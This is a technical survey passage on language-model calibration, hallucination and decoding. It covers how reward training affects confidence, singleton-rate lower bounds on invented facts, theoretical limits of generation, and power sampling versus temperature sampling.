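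In principle, the model could lower its log loss by shifting probability towards the answer that most of its attempts will reach. But to do this while writing its first lines of working, it would need to predict that answer. Chain of thought is useful because the model can't work the answer out immediately. Post-trained models with chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

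### Why log loss spreads probability and reward concentrates it

The difference between pretraining and reward training follows from their objectives. Consider a group of questions that a network cannot tell apart, where answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right 30% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the network gives A a probability of 0.7. Now suppose that training instead awards one point for each right answer. If the network gives A a probability of q, its expected reward is

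0.7q + 0.3(1 − q),

which keeps rising until q reaches 1. Reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so it gives the network no reason to keep 30% on B.

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reward training. If q₀ is the earlier model, r(y) the reward for answer y, and β the strength of the penalty, then training maximises

average reward − β × KL(q‖q₀),

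and the best distribution is proportional to q₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). In the example, where the average rewards for A and B are 0.7 and 0.3, a penalty strength of 1 moves A from 0.70 to 0.78. A strength of 0.2 moves it to 0.95. The penalty therefore limits the overconfidence but does not eliminate it.

The two objectives also have different effects when the network can't match its target exactly. Log loss minimises the forward divergence KL(p‖q), which averages over real text and becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people write. Maximising reward with the penalty is equivalent to minimising a reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), where p is now the reward-adjusted distribution. Reverse divergence averages over the model's own output, so it increases little when the model drops an answer altogether.

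For example, suppose the target p assigns a probability of 0.49 to each of two answers and 0.01 to each of two others. Suppose also that a limited model can only spread its probability evenly, at 0.25 each, or put 0.97 on one of the common answers and 0.01 on each of the other three. Forward divergence is 0.60 for the even spread and 1.57 for the concentrated one, so log loss favours the even spread. Reverse divergence is 1.27 for the even spread and 0.62 for the concentrated one, so it favours the concentrated one. A network that could match p exactly would do so under either measure. Any overconfidence would then come from the reward, which had already made the target sharper than the data.

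A model could still be calibrated after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that their theory gives no reason to expect it, and a reward that scores confidence as well as correctness could lead to calibration.

### Repairing semantic confidence with one temperature

In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) report that language models' semantic confidence is systematically miscalibrated. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they use "base" to mean such a model at temperature 1, before any recalibration. Their results therefore bear on post-training and don't contradict the claim about pretrained models.

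Their remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, τ, before the network converts the logits to probabilities. A value above 1 flattens each next-token distribution. Lamb and colleagues fitted τ on about 60,000 questions from each dataset, using losses defined on tokens, and then tested its effect on meanings. They drew 10 answers per question and grouped them with a smaller model that judges whether two answers imply each other. Of their seven ways to compute semantic confidence, the simplest is the share of answers in the leading group, the same quantity that Nakkiran and colleagues use. It gave these calibration errors, where 0 is perfect:

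| Dataset | Model | Error at τ = 1 | Error at τ = 0.5 | Error at fitted τ | Fitted τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 1.80 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral 8B | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 1.18 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 2.00 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 2.41 |
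| Natural Questions | Ministral 8B | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 1.70 |
| SQuAD | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 1.38 |
| SQuAD | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 1.75 |
| SQuAD | Ministral 8B | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 1.09 |

A temperature of 0.5 concentrates a model's answers and should worsen an overconfident model's calibration. But on TriviaQA and Natural Questions it did better than a temperature of 1, which is hard to reconcile with fitted values above 1. The better of the two fixed settings is therefore a safer baseline for the fitted temperature. Against that baseline, fitting the temperature still removes at least half of the error for Qwen on both datasets and for Llama on Natural Questions, but none for Ministral on TriviaQA.

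SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer, and the models got about 95% of its questions right. A model that is nearly always confident is therefore almost calibrated on SQuAD, so temperature scaling could improve calibration only slightly and sometimes made it worse. But scaling improved discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For Qwen, the chance that a random right answer had higher semantic confidence than a random wrong one rose from 53% at temperature 1 to 73% after scaling.

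A single temperature also worked better than more flexible methods. Adaptive temperature scaling adds a network layer that chooses a temperature for each token, and on Natural Questions it left Llama with an error of 0.149. Lamb and colleagues suggest that such a method can reduce its loss by fitting punctuation and common words, which are plentiful but carry little information about the answer. They saw its training loss fall to near zero while its semantic calibration remained poor. A single temperature can't overfit in this way. It also preserves the order of the candidate tokens at each step, but it can still change which meaning is most probable, because the probability of a meaning combines many rescaled steps.

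The success of this repair fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues. If dividing every logit by the same number improves a post-trained model's predictions, reward training has left room for the kind of easy improvement that pretraining should already have made.

### Measuring agreement in commercial models

Companies that sell access to their models often withhold token probabilities, but anyone can sample answers. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use sampled answers to define Sem-ECE, a calibration error calculated from how often each meaning appears among them. They tested five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral, drawing 50 answers per question.

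Measuring semantic calibration first requires dealing with a bias in the counting. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers, so its true semantic confidence is 50%. In 10 samples, one answer will usually be ahead by chance, and the leading answer's average share is 62%. With 50 samples, it is still 56%. Picking the leading answer and estimating its confidence from the same samples therefore overstates that confidence. The held-out version of Sem-ECE avoids this by picking the leading answer from half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half.

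This removes the upward bias but introduces a downward one when the wrong winner is selected by chance. The held-out version gave a lower measured error for all 15 combinations of model and dataset, though a lower estimate is not always more accurate. The held-out version is closer to the truth when answers are tied, but Wang and colleagues show that it can be further away when one answer has a modest lead.

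Even with this correction, calibration was poor. The held-out error ranged from 0.17, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on SimpleQA, to 0.67, for Mistral Large on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's leading answer had an average share of about 84% but was right on only 48% of the questions. As Wang and colleagues emphasise, semantic confidence measures agreement, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Counting bias of a few percentage points cannot explain gaps this large, or the largest errors that Lamb and colleagues found with 10 samples, although it may have inflated their smaller ones.

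Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on SimpleQA, among other datasets, so the dataset's difficulty alone does not explain the overconfidence. Post-training seems the likely cause, but Wang and colleagues did not test base versions of the five models, so their results cannot confirm it.

Wang and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. Sampled agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 cases. The comparison somewhat disadvantages stated confidence, because an answer without a readable percentage counted as 100% confident. In the other three cases, including Claude on SimpleQA, stated confidence was closer to accuracy. Stated confidence can be below 100% even when a model almost always repeats the same answer.

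### Confidence in a model's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, the multiple-choice set that OpenAI used for its GPT-4 calibration diagrams. Average calibration error, measured from the probabilities of the answer letters, was about 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the post-trained ones. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's, raised it to 0.22, so most of the increase came from post-training itself. The paper cites earlier work that offers two explanations: the models that supply the reward may favour confident answers whether or not they are right, and training on preferences may teach a model to ignore alternatives.

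They then presented an answer to the question either as the assistant's earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The model was more confident in the same answer when it appeared as the assistant's. The average difference was 16 percentage points when they measured the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". The effect varied widely, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the stated percentage rose by less than two points.

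The researchers tried all four options this way, including ones the model would not have chosen. A model was therefore more confident in an answer merely because that answer was attributed to the assistant. Presenting the answer as the user's suggestion reduced overconfidence without retraining. Sampled agreement avoids this bias because the model never has to judge an answer.

### Whether the studies disagree

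The 2026 studies mostly do not test the claim about base models. Lamb et al. and Wang et al. sampled meanings, but only from post-trained models. Sanz-Guerrero et al. tested base models, but used answer letters and direct questions about confidence instead. The results agree where the studies overlap. Nakkiran et al. also found post-trained models overconfident on factual questions, and the base models on MMLU were much better calibrated than their post-trained versions.

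The base models' calibration on MMLU also depended heavily on how their confidence was measured. When they stated their confidence as a percentage, their calibration errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.52, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for the letter probabilities. Pretraining had apparently given them good probabilities without the ability to report them. Nakkiran and colleagues make no claim about stated confidence, so this result does not count against their theory, but it limits what a user can learn by asking a model how confident it is.

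A real conflict would require a base model that answers directly, can predict its own answers, and is given questions like those in its training text, yet is miscalibrated on meaning. None of the three later studies looked for such a model. The evidence for semantic calibration in base models still comes mainly from four datasets of short questions whose answers a judge can mark right or wrong.

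## Why a calibrated model still invents rare facts

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 30% on each question in a set, and that answer is right for 30% of the questions. The model is semantically calibrated on those questions, but if it always states its top answer without hedging, 70% of its statements are false.

A model can be calibrated without being accurate. The 30% figure is correct, and a user who saw it would know to doubt the answer, but the user sees only a flat statement without it. Sampling makes errors more likely because it often picks an answer other than the most probable one.

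In the extreme case, the training text never mentions a person's birthday. A calibrated model can then do no better than give each date about a 1 in 365 chance, so nearly every date it samples is wrong. The number of false statements therefore depends on how often the model has to complete a sentence about a fact missing from its training text.

### Counting what the data missed

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) studied what they call arbitrary facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. No rule determines these facts, so a model can't work out ones that were missing from its training data. By contrast, a model can get systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, right by learning the rule.

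The relevant quantity is the missing mass, the probability that the next statement from a source gives a fact absent from the N statements already collected. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it using the singleton rate, the share of the N statements that give a fact appearing exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953.

A short calculation shows why this works. Let fact i turn up with probability pᵢ in each of N independent examples. The next example is new if it states fact i and none of the earlier ones did, so

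expected missing mass = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ.

Fact i appears exactly once with probability N × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all facts and dividing by N gives

expected singleton rate = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹.

The two sums differ by one factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, and the gap between them is at most 1/N.

For example, suppose 1,000 statements of birthdays include 800 about 50 celebrities and 200 about people who appear once each. The singleton rate is 20%, so roughly 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people the first 1,000 never mention. The number of singletons indicates how many similar people the data missed. The model could still get the 200 singletons right by memorising them.

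Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes ideal conditions. The documents are independent, each contains at most one fact, none contains an error, and the model writes without a prompt. They also define calibration on pieces of information instead of tokens, because old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated on tokens and yet mostly produce gibberish. If all unseen statements have the same average probability, then with at least 99% probability over training sets

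hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√N.

A calibrated model has to give facts missing from its training data, as a group, about as much probability as they have in real text. But it can't distinguish these facts from falsehoods that are also missing, so it spreads that probability over both, and most of it goes to the falsehoods because they are far more numerous.

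### Generating and judging

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues generalised this result to cover prompts, abstention, and errors other than rare facts by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with that of recognising one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version, published in *Nature*.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls the recognition task the Is-It-Valid problem. Let V be the set of valid plausible strings and E the set of erroneous ones. Half of the test examples come from real text, which the paper assumes is all valid, and half come from E, with every error equally likely. The task is to label each example as valid or erroneous. Any language model can be used for this by labeling a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

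Let err_iiv be the share of examples that the model mislabels in this way, and err the probability that it generates an error. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

As before, p is the distribution of real text and q is the model's. The last term is δ = |q(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of strings that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the difference between how often the model generates these strings and how often they occur in real text.

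The proof treats the strings on each side of the threshold separately. Above it, the mislabelled strings are errors that the model labels valid. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. So the model generates errors in this region at least twice as often as it mislabels them.

Below the threshold, the mislabelled strings are valid ones marked invalid. Twice their share of the test equals the share of real text that falls below the threshold. The share of the model's own output that falls there is the same to within δ. Each valid string there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together these strings make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. Everything else the model generates below the threshold is false. Adding the bounds for the two regions gives the theorem.

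The term |V|/|E| therefore allows for statements that are true by luck. It is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a person's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The term δ allows for a model that avoids errors by generating improbable strings less often than people write them.

### Why log loss keeps δ small

Log loss keeps δ small for the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave for meanings, but here the argument concerns one threshold instead of every level of confidence. Multiply the probability of every string in A by a number s and rescale. At s = 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to s is

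q(A) − p(A).

Its size is δ. Unless δ is zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, and ordinary training should find that change if the network can represent it.

Because δ involves only one threshold, it is a very weak notion of calibration. This makes the lower bound more general, since the theorem applies to every model that meets even this minimal requirement. Improving calibration in a stricter sense therefore doesn't avoid the bound.

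The better objection is that the evidence Kalai and colleagues cite for calibration does not measure δ. They describe how an auditor could estimate δ by comparing the share of real texts above the threshold with the share of the model's own outputs above it. But as evidence that pretrained models are calibrated, they cite the multiple-choice results for GPT-4 and those of Kadavath and colleagues, which concern related kinds of calibration. It is still reasonable to infer from the training objective that δ is small for birthdays in a large base model.

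### Twenty per cent of birthdays

To derive a rate for rare facts from the general theorem, we need err_iiv for facts the model has never seen. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) treats a birthday that the training data never mention as if it were chosen at random after training. This works because training cannot depend on that birthday.

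Suppose the trained model accepts k of the 365 dates for an unseen person. It then rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability k/365. These error rates add up to one for any k, so the model mislabels half of the dates on average, the same as random guessing. If unseen people make up 20% of the material, err_iiv is at least about 10%, and doubling that bound gives about 20%.

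Kalai and colleagues use this figure as their example. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full statement, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about 0.005. With a billion training examples the next term is also about 0.005, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 19%, less δ. With a million examples that term is 0.12, and the guarantee drops to 8%. The rule of thumb needs a great deal of data behind it.

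The percentage is also for a mix of questions that matches the training text, where Einstein's birthday comes up far more often than a clerk's. A user who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

The bound is nearly tight. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the possible answers for everyone else. With a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most 0.20 × 364/365, or just under 20%, plus a sampling term that shrinks as the data grow. So calibration requires about this many errors, but no more.

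### If the model may say "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala's original theorem left out abstention. The later version counts "I don't know" as a valid answer. The bound still holds, even if the training text contains many such answers, because log loss trains a model to abstain as often as writers do. Someone writing an obituary knows the date of birth, so obituaries hardly ever say "I don't know" where the date belongs. Training on them teaches the model to put a date there even when it hasn't learned the correct one.

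A model that has memorised every birthday in its data and says "I don't know" about everyone else never makes an error. If the singleton rate is 20% and the training text contains no abstentions, then about 20% of real text consists of dates to which this model assigns zero probability, so δ is 0.20 and the lower bound falls to zero. The theorem permits such a model, but pretraining works against it. Its log loss becomes infinite the first time a new text states one of those dates, whereas spreading probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of only 5.9.

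The bound therefore applies to base models and to any later model that keeps δ small. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated. Calibration here refers only to δ, the gap between what the model writes and what people write. A model can have a large δ and still report its confidence accurately, for example if the answers it labels "I'm about 30% sure" are right 30% of the time. Developers can aim for this in post-training, although benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining discourage it.

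Miscalibration alone does not stop a model from inventing facts. A model that gives 1 January as the birthday of every unfamiliar person is badly calibrated and still nearly always wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They proved more generally that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates too, calibrated or not. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for choosing the true ones. More training data doesn't change this for a model that continues to innovate, though Das and Srivastava add that feedback on the model's outputs might.

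### Tests on films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying the singleton rate. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. The training data were 10,000 entries sampled from a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how unevenly the entries repeated. The share of generated entries that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

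If the models had been perfectly calibrated, the bound would have required an error rate of nearly 100% at the highest singleton rate. Miscalibration has to account for the gap between that and the observed error rate, and it did rise with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied with the kind of model and the data, so they treat the bound as a guide to whether error rates will rise or fall, not as a formula for predicting their exact values.

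They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some of the training examples. In the bigram experiments, giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 entries halved the rate of false output in some cases. They also fine-tuned four older transformer models on invented biographies. With a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training, which cut the hallucination rate of one model, T5-Small, by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions held steady, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

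The 40% figure has received too much prominence. In the two GPT-2 models, which write from left to right as current chat models do, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Where the method worked, it did so by making the model favour facts it had seen often, and Miao and Kearns warn that such a model may bring up those facts too readily.

### Errors that rare facts do not explain

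When the singleton rate is zero, the bound gives no information. National capitals, for example, appear many times in any large corpus, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound doesn't easily explain invented references to books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors and publishers repeat real references on web pages, in CVs and in indexes, so their singleton rate should be low.

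Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to a different weakness. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database containing only the same training data. The Is-It-Valid theorem also covers this case, because a poor model mislabels strings. In their simplest example, a trigram model has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The model chooses the next word using only "out of", which is the same in both sentences, so it gets at least half of its endings wrong. Fixing this requires a better model, because more data would not help. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

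A developer can address the storage problem by having the model look up references in a database. But no lookup can supply a birthday that nobody recorded, so the model has to abstain in that case.

### How much depends on the ideal conditions

Most of the theorem's simplifications make it more convincing. Real training text contains falsehoods, users ask questions unlike those in the training data, and a fact can be worded in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect each of these to add errors, so a lower bound on errors in the ideal case should also hold in practice.

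Relaxing the assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern, by contrast, can reduce errors. A person's name and occupation might narrow the likely birthplace to five towns. If the model guesses evenly among them, it is wrong 80% of the time instead of nearly always. With only four wrong answers, the term 2/|E| is one half, which makes the bound useless here. If the singleton rate is 20%, the model would still get about 16% of birthplaces wrong, but the theorem would not guarantee any errors.

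Das and Srivastava point out that the original framework also has no real notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a true sentence that appears nowhere in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. This hardly matters for birthdays, but it matters a great deal for a model that draws a correct new conclusion. Their own experiment has a similar limit. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new output closely tracked the share that judges rejected, but the judges assessed whether each text was a review, not whether it was true.

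### Inevitable or negligible

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) takes a separate approach, based on the theory of computation, and reaches a conclusion that sounds much stronger. It argues that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. The proof is a diagonal argument. In one version, all computer programs are listed in order, and so are all possible questions. The correct answer to question n is then defined to differ from whatever the first n programs would answer. Program 5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every other program is likewise wrong from its own number onwards.

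The paper proves that each model errs on infinitely many questions, but only for a "truth" constructed to make that model wrong. The proof doesn't show that anyone would ask those questions. By its own account, the paper offers little insight into probabilities.

A model can hallucinate on infinitely many questions and still hallucinate rarely, because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, if the number i comes up with probability (1/2)ⁱ⁺¹, for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, then the numbers from 20 upwards form an infinite set with a total probability of about one in a million. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that, for any definition of truth and any distribution of questions, enough correct training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, even though the model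 still fails on infinitely many questions.

Their proof uses a program that memorises question–answer pairs and returns an empty string for anything else. By their formula, the program needs more than 10³⁰ examples for questions of up to 20 characters in an alphabet of 27 symbols. They also show that no method could work with much less data unless it assumed something about language. The result refutes the practical reading of the diagonal argument, but it gives no reason to expect that collecting more text will soon solve the problem. It is also compatible with the singleton-rate bound, because with that much data almost nothing remains unseen.

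The "must" in Kalai and Vempala's title has probably encouraged people to group their theorem with the diagonal argument, although they deny in the paper that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". In OpenAI's summary of the work, they write that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The calculator program says nothing false but is of little use to most people, so the practical problem is how much a model can say accurately.

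### Breadth and validity

Other theorems describe this trade-off without using probabilities of particular facts. A learner is given a list of candidate languages and sees an endless stream of valid strings from one of them, without being told which. It has to produce new valid strings. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that some algorithm, given any such list, makes only finitely many mistakes and then produces only new valid strings. This was surprising because earlier work had shown that a learner usually cannot identify the language.

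Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm at first covers a wide range of strings, including some invalid ones, and later gives up range to stay valid. They left open whether an algorithm could have both validity and breadth, meaning that it can eventually produce every unseen valid string. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) answered in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that for most collections of languages, no algorithm in a large class that includes next-token predictors can have both.

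Suppose, for example, that the language is either all the integers or all the integers from some negative cutoff upwards. A learner can easily produce valid new members, since any larger positive number will do. To achieve breadth, it must also decide which negative numbers belong. If the smallest number it has seen is −5, the cutoff may be −5, or there may be no cutoff and −6 has not come up yet. More valid examples will never settle whether there is a cutoff. A learner that always places the cutoff at the smallest number it has seen will never cover all the integers, while one that assumes there is no cutoff will produce invalid numbers if there is one.

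If someone tells the learner that −6 is not in the language, it can infer from that one invalid example that there is a cutoff. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner given both valid and invalid examples can achieve validity and breadth together for any countable list of candidates. They suggest that this is why feedback in post-training can reduce hallucination without making a model repetitive. Pretraining text does not provide this feedback because its falsehoods are not labeled as false.

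These results concern what happens in the limit, and Kalavasis and colleagues' definition counts a single invalid string as a failure, however improbable it is, so we can infer little from them about error rates in a finished model. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi and Wei (2026) relax the requirement by allowing errors to continue forever at a limited rate. They find a strict hierarchy, in which a higher permitted error rate makes it possible to generate from more collections of languages, and a similar separation when they also vary the required breadth. But the extra collections are uncountable, so they are too large to list.

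Generating a wider range of statements is worth some errors if the new ones include valuable truths. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a discovery is by definition a true statement missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions make every unseen statement equally unlikely to be true, which rules out discoveries almost entirely. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that some unseen statements are plausible candidates given the training data. If a quarter of the candidates a model proposes are true, it makes one discovery for every three false claims. Within this framework, the singleton rate limits how much a calibrated model can discover as well as how much it must invent.

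They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result newer than the model's training data. In two families of open models, training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. The repetition that reduced invented facts in some of Miao and Kearns's models might therefore also reduce discoveries.

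## The likeliest token, the likeliest string and the likeliest meaning

When a model has only half learned a fact, the chance of a false statement depends partly on how the software chooses an answer from the model's probabilities. The software can favour the most likely token at each step, the most likely complete string or the most likely meaning, and these can lead to three different answers.

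Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened. The model's first token is "In" with probability 0.6 or "During" with probability 0.4. After "In", it gives 1921, 1922 and 1923 a probability of 1/3 each. After "During", it gives "wartime" a probability of 0.9 and "peacetime" 0.1.

Greedy decoding takes "In", because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then picks one of three tied years. If it picks 1921, it asserts a year to which the model gives a total probability of only 0.2. The string "During wartime" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which makes it the mode, the single most probable string. But all three years fell in peacetime, so if the question is only whether the bridge opened in war or peace, the most likely answer is peace, with a probability of 0.64.

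Greedy decoding misses the most probable text because it chooses "In" before the network has computed what might follow. Beam search, which Welleck and colleagues describe as a generalisation of greedy decoding, keeps several partial texts at each step and extends them all. Keeping two would be enough to find "During wartime".

### Temperature and truncation

Dividing every logit by a temperature τ is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that the results sum to one. At a temperature of 1/2, the probabilities of "In" and "During" go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. As τ approaches zero, the probability of "In" approaches one and sampling turns into greedy decoding. The three years are tied, so each keeps a probability of 1/3 at any temperature.

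Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the model samples one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, then rescales their probabilities. In the bridge example, setting p = 0.8 keeps both opening tokens and all three years but removes "peacetime", because "wartime" alone reaches 0.8. With p = 0.5, "In" is the only opening token left, so the model can never produce its most probable string.

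Developers truncate because a model may give unlikely tokens too much probability. Welleck and colleagues cite a hypothesis that log loss encourages this by heavily penalising a model that gives almost no probability to a token that does occur. If one per cent of the probability at each step goes to tokens that make no sense, about 63% of hundred-token texts will contain at least one such token. Developers often truncate without changing the temperature. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, ran Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 at their recommended settings, which pair a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 or 64.

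### Sharpening whole strings

Low temperature sharpens one token at a time. The power distribution instead sharpens complete strings:

π_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α,

where the sum runs over every possible string y′. An exponent α of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and a very large one puts nearly all the probability on the mode.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sharpen Without Search* why this might help. A correct answer can be more probable than any single wrong one and still be sampled less than half the time, because the wrong answers have more probability in total. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong ones have 0.1 each. Ordinary sampling is then right 30% of the time. An exponent of 2 raises that to 56%, and an exponent of 4 to 92%.

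People often assume that sampling at temperature 1/α draws from the power distribution. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that it does not, and the bridge example shows how large the difference can be:

| Answer | Original probability | Temperature 1/2 | Power distribution, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In" and any year | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| "In 1921" | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
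| "During wartime" | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| "During peacetime" | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

The gap comes from rescaling at every step. Squaring a set of probabilities makes their total less than one, and the total is smaller when they are evenly spread. The squared probabilities of the three years after "In" add up to 1/3, while the two squares after "During" add up to 0.82. The power distribution keeps these totals, so "In" has a weight of 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.12 and "During" has 0.16 × 0.82 = 0.13, which gives "In" a share of 0.48. Low-temperature sampling rescales the second step's total to one after either opening, which removes the penalty for leading to an uncertain continuation.

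Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Scalable Power Sampling*. Under the power distribution, the weight of a next token v is

p(v | text so far)^α × ζ(v),

where ζ(v) is the sum, over all possible continuations after v, of their probabilities raised to the power α. Low-temperature sampling leaves out ζ. The two methods agree on the last token, when nothing remains to be written, but they can be very far apart before that. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that the distance between them can come arbitrarily close to its maximum even for strings of two tokens.

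### Where the gains from power sampling come from

Nobody can compute ζ exactly for a real model, because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Their program drafts some text, picks a random position in it, and writes a new ending from there. The chance of accepting the new version depends on the probabilities of both versions, raised to the power α, and on how likely the program is to propose each one from the other. After enough rounds, the surviving text is a sample from the power distribution, but the number of rounds needed can be impractically large.

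They tested three small models with an exponent of 4. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. A version trained by reinforcement learning on similar problems solved 78.5%. Power sampling came close to that result without extra training, but it generated about nine times as many tokens as usual. Low temperature alone gave 19 of the 25 percentage points that power sampling gained over ordinary sampling.

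Talwar, Nemeth and Moss challenged the explanation in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026). They argue that the samplers never reach the power distribution on a realistic compute budget and instead select high-probability strings. At an exponent of 4, Karan and Du's method accepted new endings almost entirely according to whether they were more probable than the ones they would replace. A rival method, Power-SMC, grows many candidate texts in parallel and copies the promising ones. Of its initial 64 candidates, only about eight still had substantial weight within 64 tokens.

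Talwar and colleagues then tried a much cruder procedure. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable of 16 partial texts and copies them. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0% of MATH500, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it did worse than Power-SMC, but generating several answers and keeping the most probable one did slightly better.

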